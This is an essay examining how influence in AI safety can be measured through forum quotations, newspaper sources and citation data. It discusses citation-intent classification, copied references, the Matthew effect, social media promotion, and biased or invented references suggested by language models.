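People quote sentences that make sense on their own. One entry in the archived *Best of Rationality Quotes*, with 105 points, parodies a television science fiction scene in which the captain is about to defy the odds. He stops to ask where his officer got such a precise figure. The joke makes a point about false precision, and readers need no background to understand it. A technical argument about the same problem might change more minds but contain no line that anyone wants to repeat.

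Quotations also reflect shared taste. Chesterton's high rank surprised one reader in 2011, who noted that at least half of his top quotations came from books arguing for Catholicism. Another user found the quotations themselves perfectly rational. Chesterton's score doesn't show that he made LessWrong more Catholic, because users quoted the sentences they agreed with without accepting his conclusion.

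A famous name can lend a sentence authority, which is Gilbert's account of citation applied to quotations. Hiding the names from voters could test how much this matters. One user proposed a thread with attributions in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that readers would see the author only if they decoded the name. If Einstein's quotations had scored noticeably lower in such a thread, that would suggest that some of their usual votes were due to his name.

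A quotation also does not show that the person who posted it had read the author. The user Rain, who had contributed 54 quotations by the end of 2010, listed the sources as the technology site Slashdot, a personal archive built up over years of internet reading, a daily quotation service, films and television, and a book of quotations. This resembles the copied references that Broadus found in sociobiology papers. An Einstein quotation taken from a daily service is better evidence of how the service selects quotations than of Einstein's influence on Rain.

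A few prolific contributors can also shape the list. Rain, Yudkowsky and RichardKennaway together posted 182 of about 1,140 quotations, or 16 percent, despite a limit of five per person in each thread. Yudkowsky posted 47 of these, so he probably affected the ranking more by choosing quotations than by being quoted.

Varga found a good way to separate quantity from quality among the contributors. For someone who posted m quotations scoring T in total, he calculated the probability that m quotations drawn at random from the whole set would score at least T. Kennaway's 81 quotations averaged 8.77 points, and random draws would do at least as well about 12 percent of the time. Rain's 54 averaged 12.48, which random draws would match less than once in 10,000 tries. The same calculation would work for quoted authors if someone first identified them correctly. It would show whether readers particularly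 liked Feynman's quotations or users simply posted many of them.

The scores are not very reliable. Varga noticed that recent quotations had a large advantage, and that those posted mid-month did badly because the thread had already gone quiet. He suggested dividing each score by the median for its month, but thought nobody cared enough. Publishing the first collection also changed the scores, because readers went back to the old threads and cast 173 upvotes and 11 downvotes within a week.

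Above all, quotation counts miss arguments that people restate in their own words, just as citation counts miss arguments that writers use without citing anyone. Even a direct quotation can credit the wrong person for an idea. The August 2009 thread includes Yudkowsky's remark that ignorance "exists in the map, not in the territory", followed by the reply "Got that one from Jaynes", meaning the physicist E.T. Jaynes. The quotation credits Yudkowsky for the wording, but the idea's source appears only in the reply, which Varga's script would have ignored.

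### Whom newspapers quote on AI

Newspapers are another place to count quotations, and journalists choose speakers partly for the same reasons that forum users choose sentences. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues describe earlier research by Nölleke in which an expert's value to journalists depended mainly on practical and superficial qualities, such as reliability, prominence and concise speech, while expertise received only a brief mention.

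Among studies of the press, *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* comes closest to examining who speaks about AI risk. The study collected 2,705 texts that six Spanish newspapers published between December 2022 and November 2023, and analysed 878 statements to identify the types of risk and the main speakers. Linking each statement to a speaker and a risk is the right design, because a person journalists often quote on new products may never discuss their dangers.

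Studies of AI coverage in general disagree about how much companies dominate it. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 percent of the people quoted, and 61 percent of those mentioned, worked in the commercial technology industry. Lüders and colleagues found scientists and businesspeople almost equally represented in ten German newspapers' coverage of text-generating AI from November 2022 to April 2024. In a 2018 study of British coverage, described in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, 33 percent of unique sources came from industry, almost twice the share from academia.

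These percentages are not directly comparable because the studies cover different countries, years and subjects, and may also use different units. A chief executive who appears in thirty articles counts as one unique source but thirty appearances, so counting unique sources can understate how dominant an industry with a few very prominent speakers seems to readers. All three studies also classify people by sector, so their results are of little help in identifying which individuals shaped the debate.

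*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish press, distinguishes between short-term and long-term risk, although it counts who wrote the articles instead of who was quoted in them. Academics wrote 31 of its 74 articles. Those on long-term risk came most often from people in mathematics, economics or philosophy, and none came from a computer scientist. The same person wrote all four of the articles by mathematicians, so they are weak evidence that mathematicians as a group were unusually worried about AI.

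## What a citation says about the work cited

The Spanish press study linked each statement to a type of risk as well as a speaker, but an ordinary citation graph shows only that one work refers to another. If five papers cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, each adds one arrow to the graph, whatever its reason for citing the book. One might build a mathematical model of an argument in the book, another might mention it while introducing the subject, a third might compare its predictions with newer ones, a fourth might include it because reviewers expect it, and a fifth might argue that Bostrom is wrong.

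### Sorting citations by purpose

ACL-ARC, a standard dataset for telling such citations apart, contains 1,941 citations from papers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Each citation is in one of six categories. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) presented an early version and also recorded whether each citation was essential for understanding the paper's contribution or only positioned the paper among other work.

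| Purpose | What the citing paper does | Share of ACL-ARC | Essential, in the 2016 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | gives relevant information about the subject | 51% | 0% |
| Uses | uses the cited work's data or methods | 19% | 98% |
| Comparison or contrast | points out similarities or differences | 18% | 23% |
| Motivation | shows why data, goals or methods are needed | 5% | 7% |
| Extension | builds on the cited work's data or methods | 4% | 95% |
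| Future | names the cited work as a possible next step | 4% | 0% |

Overall, about a quarter of the citations in the 2016 version were essential.

The scheme has no category for courtesy citations or criticism. A courtesy citation would probably count as background, and a criticism as comparison or motivation. Jurgens and colleagues chose not to label praise and criticism because earlier studies had found that negative citations were rare. Praise and criticism are also hard to label consistently, since authors often mix them.

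To create training data, two people labelled every citation and settled their disagreements. The program learned from clues such as the section a citation appears in, phrases like "we extend", and how often the paper mentions the cited work. In testing, the team held back all the citations from one paper at a time, so the program never labelled a paper it had trained on.

The usual score combines precision P (the share of the program's labels that are right) and recall R (the share of true cases it finds):

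F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Averaged over the categories, the 2016 program scored 0.50, compared with 0.07 for a program that labels every citation "background". Its precision for essential citations was 68 percent and its recall 56 percent. In one case, it mislabeled a citation of ImageNet, a large image database, as background, although the citing paper linked German nouns to ImageNet and depended on it for data. The sentence containing the citation only described ImageNet, and the link to German nouns appeared in the sentence before it.

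Newer classifiers do much better on the same kind of text. *Leveraging GANs for citation intent classification* (Bezerra, Silva and Amancio, 2025) combines a language model trained on scientific papers with a second network that produces fake examples, which helps the classifier learn when few labelled ones are available. It scored 0.82 on ACL-ARC and 0.89 on SciCite, a larger dataset with only three categories (background, method and result). But on a third dataset it scored only 0.26, below an earlier competition's best score of 0.34. Anyone who wants to use such a classifier on AI safety papers, let alone forum posts, should first label a few hundred citations by hand and test the classifier on them.

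### Removing the background citations

Bezerra and colleagues then ran their classifier on 149,375 citations in arXiv papers. It labelled 57 percent as background, 40 percent as method and 3 percent as result. They built a citation graph of 76,640 papers and removed one category of citation at a time. Without background citations, the graph lost 62 percent of its links and half its papers, and the number of disconnected pieces rose from 340 to 2,267. Without method citations, it lost only 20 percent of its links. These figures are approximate at best, because removing the background citations deleted about 20,000 more links than the classifier had labelled as background.

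The rankings changed too. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks, rose from second to first by PageRank. A well-known paper on dividing images into regions fell from 6th to 24th by PageRank and from 9th to 22nd by citation count. The study did not test how much the rankings would change if the same number of citations were removed at random. Chance probably doesn't explain such large falls, since Jeong and colleagues found that heavily cited papers tend to stay near the top when citations are removed at random.

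Leaving background citations out of a measure of influence could make the measure worse in AI safety. Thousands of researchers use Adam because it is a convenient default, so their citations show reliance but not necessarily influence. A researcher who entered the field because of *Superintelligence* would most likely cite it in the opening paragraph of a paper, where a classifier would label the citation as background. Removing such citations would favour people who made tools over people who made arguments. It is better to publish a separate count for each purpose of citation.

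### Citing to disagree

Published criticism of an author's work adds to the author's citation count. For example, *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises two articles by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and his colleagues for neglecting earlier research. The post has to cite both articles to make its case, so a count that includes forum posts would raise Olah's total.

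Citations that criticize a work arguably count as influence because they show that the work set its critics' agenda, as the studies of AI scheming did. They are also indirect evidence that the work persuaded someone, because people rarely bother to refute a claim that nobody believes. If fifty papers argue against a forecast, it has probably convinced someone, even if it convinced none of the papers' authors.

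The case against counting critical citations as influence is that the critics' beliefs stay the same. A claim that a hundred papers cite as a standard mistake would rank high and mislead a reader who wanted to know whose views prevailed. Critics may also choose a target for convenience. If Yudkowsky had never written "AGI Ruin", some of its critics would have picked another statement of the same position and written much the same work.

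Hostile citations belong in a measure of who set the agenda, but not in a measure of who persuaded people. Bezerra and colleagues describe versions of PageRank that give critical citations less weight than favourable ones. This weighting suits a measure of persuasion, but it would understate the influence of an author whose errors provoked a decade of useful research.

Identifying hostile citations requires reading beyond the sentence that contains the reference. Authors may praise a work when they introduce it and explain its faults a few lines later, so a program that reads only the first sentence would classify the citation as positive.

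### Ideas that lose their source

An idea's influence can also grow while citations to its source decline. The idea becomes so familiar that writers stop naming its source, and eventually many of them don't know it. Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Engineers, for example, use calculus without citing Newton or Leibniz. Citation counts therefore underestimate influence most for the most successful ideas, which are the ones an analyst most wants to find.

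The term "mechanistic interpretability" shows how this can begin within a few years. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah coined it and first used it publicly in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020. He wanted to distinguish his attempts to work out a network's internal algorithms from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic published the first explicit definition, which compared the work to reverse engineering a computer program, and a 2024 workshop used similar wording. By then, many people used the term for any study of a model's internals, or even for all research on interpreting AI systems.

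Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the 2020 article because the history of the term is their subject. The Alignment Forum post on blind spots discusses Olah's work at length but abbreviates the term to "MI" without saying where it came from. Transformer's article on insularity uses the term without mentioning Olah. Writers do sometimes credit the source of a familiar term. More than twenty years after Bostrom's 2003 paper, the same article credits it with popularising the paperclip maximizer.

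An analyst can measure this loss by searching the full text of a corpus for a term and calculating, for each year, the share of texts using the term that also cite its source. Suppose 20 of the 25 texts that used a term in 2021 cited its source, and 100 of 1,000 did in 2026. Yearly citations would have grown fivefold while use of the term grew fortyfold. The method only works for ideas with a distinctive name, and it measures use of the name more reliably than use of the idea.

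Credit can also move to a later work. In activation patching, a researcher copies internal values from one run of a neural network into another to see which of them change the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020, but a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda attributed it to a 2022 paper. Newcomers who trusted the guide would have cited the wrong paper in good faith, making it look like the source of the method in citation counts.

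### Rediscovery in interpretability

The confusion over activation patching is part of a wider complaint by NLP researchers. They had been analysing the internals of neural language models since at least 2016, and had a popular workshop on the subject from 2018. Mechanistic interpretability started with image models and moved to language models in 2021. Until mid-2023, its researchers mostly shared their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers didn't know the mechanistic interpretability community existed, and that community's popular tutorials often began their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022.

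When the newcomers began publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a professor at the Technion, wrote that one paper failed to engage with about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Probing means training a small classifier on a network's internal values to learn what information they contain.

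The blind spots post makes a similar criticism from within AI safety. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described "entanglement" between the neurons of a network, and a large literature followed. Olah's 2020 article called neurons that respond to several unrelated things "polysemantic" and mentioned the entanglement research once, without a citation. The post acknowledges that a 2022 paper from Anthropic discussed that research much more thoroughly. The two groups studied closely related problems under different names, so a keyword search for either name would miss much of the other group's work, and few citations would link the two.

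One reader of the post objected that reinventing and reframing ideas was valuable and that the post had attacked a weak version of the case for it. Another thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for one of the post's examples, the similarity between interpretability and writing programs automatically. Saphra and Wiegreffe sympathise with the complaint but concede that Olah's approach was new in computer vision and that some later findings on language models went beyond earlier research. They also credit the newcomers with making the whole subject popular.

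Readers of Transformer's article replied that most of its criticism was a few years out of date and that most researchers in the MATS training programme now publish at major conferences. The second point answers the complaint that the community avoids academic venues, but researchers who publish at conferences may still not cite earlier work. Machine learning researchers were already neglecting NLP before mechanistic interpretability arrived. Saphra found that at ICML in 2020, more than three times as many papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any of the main NLP ones.

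Whether missing citations distort a measure of influence depends on why they are missing. If interpretability researchers rediscovered probing on their own, the citation counts are accurate as a measure of influence, because the earlier NLP papers deserved credit for coming first but did not influence the researchers who failed to cite them. If the researchers picked up the method from a colleague or a software library, the missing citations hide real influence. Rediscovery also reduces the influence of the later authors, because some of their readers would have learned the method from NLP anyway.

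### References copied from other papers

While some influences go uncited, some citations refer to works that the citing author never opened. In *Read before you cite!*, a short paper from 2002, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate how often this happens. Of the about 4,300 citations to a famous 1973 physics paper, 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page or year. There were only 45 different misprints, and one appeared 78 times.

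If D is the number of distinct misprints and T the total, then at least T − D citers repeated someone else's mistake. Assuming that the other D had consulted the original, the share who did so is

R ≈ D/T = 45/196 = 0.23.

This assumption is generous, because someone can copy a reference and add a new misprint. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a model in which each new citer finds the reference in an earlier paper, then consults the original with probability R or copies the reference with probability 1 − R. Either way, the citer makes a new misprint with probability M. If t is the share of citations with a misprint, then once this share has settled,

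t = M + (1 − R)(1 − M)t.

The first term covers new misprints and the second covers old ones that someone copied exactly. With N citations in total, t is T/N and M is about D/N, which gives

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D) = 0.22.

The share had not yet settled, and correcting for that lowers this figure to 0.17. The authors concluded that only about 20 percent of citers had read the original. Their *Theory of citing* (2011) extended the method to twelve physics papers, where the formula gave values of R from 11 to 58 percent.

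Critics mostly objected to the inference that people who copy a reference haven't read the paper. Princeton CITP's *Sloppy Science*, a blog post, points out that a researcher can read a paper one day and copy its publication details from another source on a different day. Simkin and Roychowdhury had defined a "reader" as anyone who consulted the original or another trusted source when preparing the reference list. They later admitted that they couldn't strictly prove that people who copy a reference haven't read the paper, but they thought this was the simplest explanation.

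Eugene Garfield (2007), who founded the citation index that supplied Simkin and Roychowdhury's data, raised another problem in a mailing-list thread titled *A mathematical theory of citing*. The index groups variants of a reference together, so it can make citers appear to share a mistake that only one of them made. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 misprinted references against the original articles and found 16 of them correct there. Some authors had also repeated their own misprints, and allowing for this raised the simple estimate from 23 to 29 percent. Coincidence is a less convincing explanation, because even a misprint with a one in fifty chance of occurring each time should have appeared about 4 times among the 196, not 78.

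The true share of readers could be well above 20 percent. A physicist who had studied citation statistics put it at 50 percent, according to ORI's *How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003), a newsletter item from the US government's research integrity office. The evidence for widespread copying is stronger than the evidence for any exact figure. A 2012 article about errors in the social sciences contained a faulty reference that 21 other papers repeated exactly, according to Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard*.

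The method would be harder to apply to recent AI safety papers. Many authors now download references from the same online databases, so a mistake that appears in two papers may come from the database. Influence depends on where the citer got the idea. If a researcher learns an argument from a survey and copies its reference to Bostrom, Bostrom gets the citation even though the survey was the direct influence. Bostrom may still have influenced the researcher indirectly, through the survey.

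### When errors average out

The biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts concluded that citation counts are a poor measure of influence. Their 1986 study found that papers on the history of genetics cited only 30 percent of the influences visible in their text. They also argued that authors credit reviews instead of original work, leave out what they learned in conversation, and cite for many reasons that a count treats as equal. Defenders of citation counts, such as Henry Small, replied that totals can still be informative because errors in individual papers may cancel out.

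A simple model shows when this works. Suppose an author influenced x texts, and each of them cites the author with probability p, independently of the others. The expected count is px, with a standard deviation of

√(xp(1 − p)).

If two authors influenced 1,000 and 800 texts, and p is 0.3 for both, their expected counts are 300 and 240, with standard deviations of about 14 and 13. The counts would rank them correctly about 999 times in 1,000, even though 70 percent of the citations are missing. If they had influenced only 100 and 80 texts, the ranking would be correct roughly five times in six. The defence therefore holds for large numbers if p is the same for everyone.

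Citation counts fail as a comparison of influence when the texts each author influenced cite them at different rates. Suppose a forum writer influenced 1,000 texts but only 10 percent cite her, while a university press author influenced 400 and half cite him. He can expect 200 citations to her 100, even though she influenced more texts. In a corpus ten times larger, the expected counts are 2,000 and 1,000, so the ranking is still wrong but looks much more certain because the counts are larger.

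Many of the errors in AI safety are biased in one direction like this. Besides the bias against forum posts, writers are most likely to omit citations for the most familiar ideas. Similarly, in a 2010 study of biogeography, the MacRobertses found that authors cited some types of influential work and routinely left out others. Copying also makes the errors less independent. If a hundred newcomers copy their references from one guide that leaves out the early NLP research, a hundred papers will leave it out too.

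Forgotten references and misprints are more likely to cancel out, so an analyst should concentrate on estimating p, the share of texts using a source that cite it, for different kinds of source. The analyst could collect a few hundred passages that clearly use an idea from a known forum post or book, and check how many cite it. If 10 percent of the passages using posts and 50 percent of those using books did so, dividing each author's count by the matching share would put the forum writer back ahead, with 1,000 texts to 400. The correction is rough because it relies on someone recognising uncited ideas, and it can't account for authors whose works are missing from the database.

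## Age, fame, promotion and AI-written references

Even if writers cited every source they used, some works would still collect more citations than others of equal value, for example because they are older, their authors are famous or a popular account recommended them. Since about 2023, language models have also supplied some of the references in research papers, and these models suggest some kinds of work more often than others.

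### Comparing works of the same year and topic

An old paper has had longer to collect citations, but dividing its count by its age doesn't make it comparable with a new one, because the number of papers that could cite it also changes over time. By the narrow conference count described earlier, a safety paper from 2019 had few papers that could cite it in its first year, while one from 2025 had hundreds.

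Jie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, examined 17,942 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, published between 2005 and 2024. The most-cited year was 2017 at ICML and NeurIPS and 2015 at ICLR, although older papers had had up to twelve years longer to collect citations. The team therefore compared each paper only with others from the same year. A paper's percentile is

(papers from its year with the same number of citations or fewer) / (all papers from its year).

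A common alternative is to divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. Suppose a 2016 paper has 120 citations when the average for its group is 80, and a 2024 paper has 30 when the average is 10. The older paper scores 1.5 and the newer one 3, so the newer one has done better relative to its group. One very highly cited paper can raise the average and lower the score of every other paper in the group. The percentile largely avoids this, but it gives the top paper a score of 1 whether it leads by one citation or a thousand.

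Topics need the same treatment, since a paper on a crowded subject has more potential citers. An analyst can group papers by topic, as Kirchner and colleagues did, or find the closest matches for each paper. CausalCite, a method described in *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), represents each paper's content as a list of numbers and uses these lists to find the most similar papers. It then averages these matches, weighted by similarity, to estimate what would have happened without the paper. This estimate is closer to the definition of influence than a raw count is. The results correlated highly with experts' ratings of about 1,000 papers.

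Adjusting for topic can also hide influence. An author who starts a popular line of research raises the average for the papers used for comparison. If Bostrom and Yudkowsky created much of the audience for writing about AI risk, comparing them only with others who wrote about AI risk would remove part of the influence the analyst wants to measure. It is safer to always adjust for year and to show results with and without the adjustment for topic.

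### Two equally good papers

Works of the same age, topic and quality can have very different counts, because people tend to cite works that others already cite. They find these works in reference lists, sometimes copy the reference, and expect readers to recognise them. This is called cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect.

A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Papers X and Y are equally good and have one citation each. Each new citation goes to one of them with a probability equal to that paper's share of the citations so far. The first is equally likely to go to either. If X gets it, X has two of the three citations and a two-thirds chance of getting the next. After two new citations, it is equally likely that X received both, that Y received both, or that each received one.

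The same pattern holds for any number of new citations, n. Consider a particular order in which X receives k of them and Y receives n − k. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps gives

k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!,

whatever the order. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) possible orders, so the probability that X receives exactly k is

1/(n + 1).

This doesn't depend on k, so every division of the citations is equally likely. After 98 new citations, X is equally likely to have any total from 1 to 99, and in 38 of those 99 cases one of the papers has more than 80 of the 100 citations. In the long run, X's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so each paper has a 20 percent chance of ending with more than 80 percent of the citations, and the chance that one of them does is 40 percent. If a coin flip decided each new citation instead, the chance that either paper would have more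 than 80 of the first 100 would be less than one in a billion.

Early citations matter most because a paper's expected final share of citations equals its current share. If paper X starts with two citations and paper Y with one, X's expected share of their combined final total is two-thirds, and X has a three in four chance of finishing ahead. If both have 50 citations and X gains one more, its expected share rises only to 50.5 percent.

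Papers differ in quality, and the model can include this. Suppose each citation of X attracts further citations at a rate 10 percent higher than each citation of Y. X would eventually receive nearly all new citations, but when the two papers have 100 citations between them, X would be ahead only about 60 percent of the time. A modest difference in counts is therefore weak evidence of a difference in quality. Resampling the citing works doesn't reveal this uncertainty, because it takes the leader's head start as given.

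### Well-connected authors

A famous author can give a paper the early lead that cumulative advantage then enlarges. Jie and colleagues looked for this effect in their conference papers. For each paper, they built a network of who had written with whom before it appeared, so the paper's own success could not affect its authors' positions. One of their measures, closeness centrality, is high for authors who are a few steps from everyone else. For author i in a network of N people, it is

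Cᵢ = (N − 1) / Σⱼ dᵢⱼ,

where dᵢⱼ is the smallest number of co-authorship links between authors i and j. Someone who had written with everybody would score 1, and someone two links away from everybody would score 0.5.

Closeness correlated somewhat more strongly with a paper's citation percentile when the network included long-standing connections. The correlation was 0.39 when the network covered the previous 16 years and 0.31 when it covered only the previous year.

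Well-connected authors may also write about more popular subjects. To allow for this, the team trained a language model to predict citation percentiles from the papers' text. A regression with these predictions and several other controls explained 60.5 percent of the variation among papers from 2015 to 2020. Adding closeness raised this to 60.8 percent. The team concludes that network position significantly drives differences in citations, but such a small gain suggests that subject, venue and the other controls account for most of the original correlation.

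The gain from adding centrality may be understated, though. On papers the language model had not seen, its predictions correlated at 0.70 with the real percentiles, accounting for about 48 percent of the variation. The regression probably fits better than this partly because it includes papers from the model's training data, for which the predictions are unrealistically good. That would leave too little variation for centrality to explain.

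Jie and colleagues also looked at papers with a co-author whose centrality was at least 50 percent higher than the first author's. Other things equal, having such a co-author was associated with a gain of about four percentile points for a paper in the middle of the ranking. The co-author's fame may have attracted citations, or the co-author may have improved the experiments in ways not described in the abstract, and the data can't separate these explanations.

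### Promotion on social media

A recommendation from a popular account can also give a paper an early lead. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied over 8,000 machine learning papers that two such accounts on Twitter (now X), AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, shared between December 2018 and October 2023. The accounts shared half of the papers within 24 hours of their appearance on arXiv and 95 percent within a week, too early to have picked them for their citation counts.

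The team paired each shared paper with one that neither account had shared. Each pair matched on year, venue, open access, number of authors, topic, and the h-index and citation count of both the first author and the most prominent author. Papers shared by AK had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. The medians for Komatsuzaki were 31 and 12.

Matching rules out the traits it uses, such as age and author fame, as explanations for why the shared papers did better, as far as those traits are well measured. It can't rule out differences that nobody recorded, among which Weissburg and colleagues name novelty and hype. They also did not match on employer, so a paper from a leading AI company could be matched with one from a little-known university. The influencers presumably chose papers they expected to interest people, and other researchers might have noticed those papers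 anyway.

To reduce this problem, the team used peer reviewers' scores, which they assumed a tweet would not affect. If shared papers were simply better, they should have higher scores too. The estimated effect is

(H₁ − R₁) − (H₀ − R₀),

where H₁ is the proportion of shared papers that are highly cited, R₁ is the proportion with high review scores, and H₀ and R₀ are the same proportions for the other papers. Without the correction, sharing was associated with a 19-point higher chance of being in the more-cited half and a 9-point higher chance of being in the top tenth. The correction reduced the effects, but they remained clearly above zero. It is only as good as the scores, however. Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound enough to accept, which is different from whether people will be excited about it, and scores were available for only 939 of 7,222 pairs.

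Random assignment deals with unrecorded differences between papers because chance decides which ones get promoted. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024), 11 scientists with an average of about 15,000 followers at the start tweeted 110 randomly chosen papers in ecology and related fields. Each paper had four controls from the same journal and month. On the day of the tweet, the tweeted papers were downloaded 3.9 times as often as the controls. After three years, they had 7 percent more citations in Web of Science and 12 percent more in Google Scholar, but neither difference was statistically significant. Another trial, *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, followed 162 papers for about a year. The promoted papers received more attention online, but the median citation count was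 one in both groups.

These trials don't rule out a modest effect from promotion. Branch and colleagues' results are compatible with a true gain of 10 percent, and one large campaign they review, which included press releases and videos, raised citations by 11 to 19 percent, depending on the database. But the trials make it doubtful that a tweet alone doubles a paper's citations. The influencers' choice of papers probably explains much of the gap between 24 and 14. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that scientists with more followers tend to tweet papers with more impact, as one would expect if popular accounts choose well.

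Machine learning could still differ from ecology because its researchers depend more on social media to find new work. Each of Branch and colleagues' tweets also sent only about 18 readers to the paper it shared. The author AK shared most often was Sergey Levine, with 85 papers. He was also the most prolific author in the agent alignment cluster of the 2022 map, so a citation ranking of that cluster could partly reflect which papers AK shared. A newsletter editor with more good AI safety papers than space could test the effect by choosing among them at random and comparing the citations of the included and omitted papers two years later.

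### References that language models suggest

Authors increasingly use language models to find references or to draft the paragraphs that contain them. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) tested which papers the models suggest. They took 166 machine learning papers with 3,066 references, removed the names of the cited works from the text, and asked GPT-4 to fill the gaps without searching the web.

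About 64 percent of the references GPT-4 suggested were real. Their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the references the human authors chose. The difference remained after the team accounted for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

Newer models also tend to suggest highly cited papers when they work without a search tool. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed whole citation sentences from 1,746 papers on natural language processing and had six models rewrite the sentences. Depending on the model, the suggested papers were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as the ones humans had chosen for the same kind of citation.

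The models were also less likely than humans to cite a work to criticise it or contrast it with the citing paper. They did so in 11 to 17 percent of their citations, compared with 19 percent for humans. When a human sentence was critical, the model's replacement was critical at most about half the time. If authors accept such sentences, a measure that separates criticism from support will overstate how much later writers agreed with famous works. However, the models cited people further from the author's circle of collaborators, which could reduce the advantage of being well connected.

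AI models can favour popular papers even when the signs of fame are hidden. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, gave eleven models from three companies groups of 30 real papers with invented author names, reassigned dates and no citation counts. Each model could cite at most ten papers per group. The most popular tenth of the 120 papers received 23 to 30 percent of the citations, compared with 15.6 percent for random choices. Models from different companies favoured largely the same papers. Eight human experts who did part of the task showed no comparable pattern, but one of them did most of the experts' share, so this is limited evidence about experts in general.

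The models' shared preferences about which works to cite don't cancel out in citation totals as individual preferences can, even if authors use products from competing companies.

Evidence from actual use is more mixed. Asta, a research tool from the nonprofit institute Ai2, searches for papers before it writes. In *Making AI citations count with Asta*, Atmakuri, Singh and Downey (2025) found that the top 1 percent of papers received 10.4 percent of Asta's citations, compared with 23.2 percent of citations in human-written papers over the same months. They corrected an earlier version that overstated the difference. Asta spreads its citations more evenly, but this does not show that it favours obscure work, because the team ranked papers separately for Asta and for human authors. The five papers Asta cites most are all famous ones on language models.

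*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints and found that scientists who use the models cite younger and less-cited work, including more books. These scientists may differ from others in other ways that affect what they cite, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that AI assistance always favours famous papers. The effect probably depends on whether the tool searches for references or relies on its training data. A chatbot without search is more likely to suggest *Superintelligence* as a reference on the dangers of advanced AI than a little-known forum post with the same argument.

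### References to papers that don't exist

Authors sometimes cite references that a language model invented, without noticing. Florian Tramèr of SPY Lab was among the first to look for these on arXiv. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest analyses so far, covers 111 million references in arXiv, PubMed Central and two other collections. The team searched for each title in scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Such searches always miss some genuine references, so the team counted only the increase in failures since language models came into wide use.

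They estimated that by August 2025, 0.39 percent of references on arXiv were invented. At about 30 references per paper, that is one invented reference for every eight or nine papers. They projected 146,932 invented references across the four collections for 2025. Most were scattered among papers whose other references were real, and arXiv's moderators stopped only about a fifth of them.

Figures for 2026 show a further rise in invented references. An analysis led by Maxim Topaz found one in 1 of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a large computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

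Both large studies found that invented references are increasing, but their estimates of the rate differ widely. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central in August 2025 implies about one invented reference for every seven papers, dozens of times the rate Topaz's group found. Topaz's group tried to confirm that each reference was fabricated, while Zhao and colleagues attributed the whole increase in failed searches to language models. The true rate could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

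Many invented references have invented authors, but others name real people. When Zhao and colleagues could match the supposed authors to real profiles, those people had 58 percent more citations than authors named in comparable real references. Such references have little effect on a ranking based on OpenAlex, which drops references to works it doesn't hold. But a program that matches titles loosely may count an invented reference as a citation of a real paper with a similar title. Google Scholar already contains entries for papers that exist only in other papers' reference lists, and these could add to an author's total there.

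Invented references make up well under 1 percent of all references, too few to reorder the top of most rankings. They are more useful as a sign that an author relied on a language model for the rest of the list. Zhao and colleagues found that the genuine references in papers with invented ones also leaned towards prominent authors, more than those in similar papers did. Language models may not be responsible for the whole difference, because inexperienced authors are more likely to include invented references and might cite famous people anyway.

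An analyst can check how much a ranking depends on recent citation habits by counting citations from papers published before 2023 separately from those in later papers. If an author rises only in the later count, the analyst should read a sample of those citations before concluding that the author's influence has grown. The rise could have ordinary causes, such as the release of ChatGPT, which brought many new people to the subject.

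Aaron Tay, a librarian in Singapore, reports that academic search tools almost never produce invented references, because they retrieve real papers and check every citation with ordinary code. arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban if there is clear proof that they failed to check a model's output. Neither measure stops authors from citing a real paper they haven't read that a model suggested because it was famous. Such citations also enter the text that developers use to train later models, which could strengthen the models' tendency to suggest famous papers.

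### Chasing a ranking

Publishing a ranking gives people a reason to raise their own position. Atmakuri and colleagues warn that their list of the papers Asta cites most would lose its meaning if researchers began writing papers to get onto it. This is Goodhart's law, the subject of Garrabrant's forum post.

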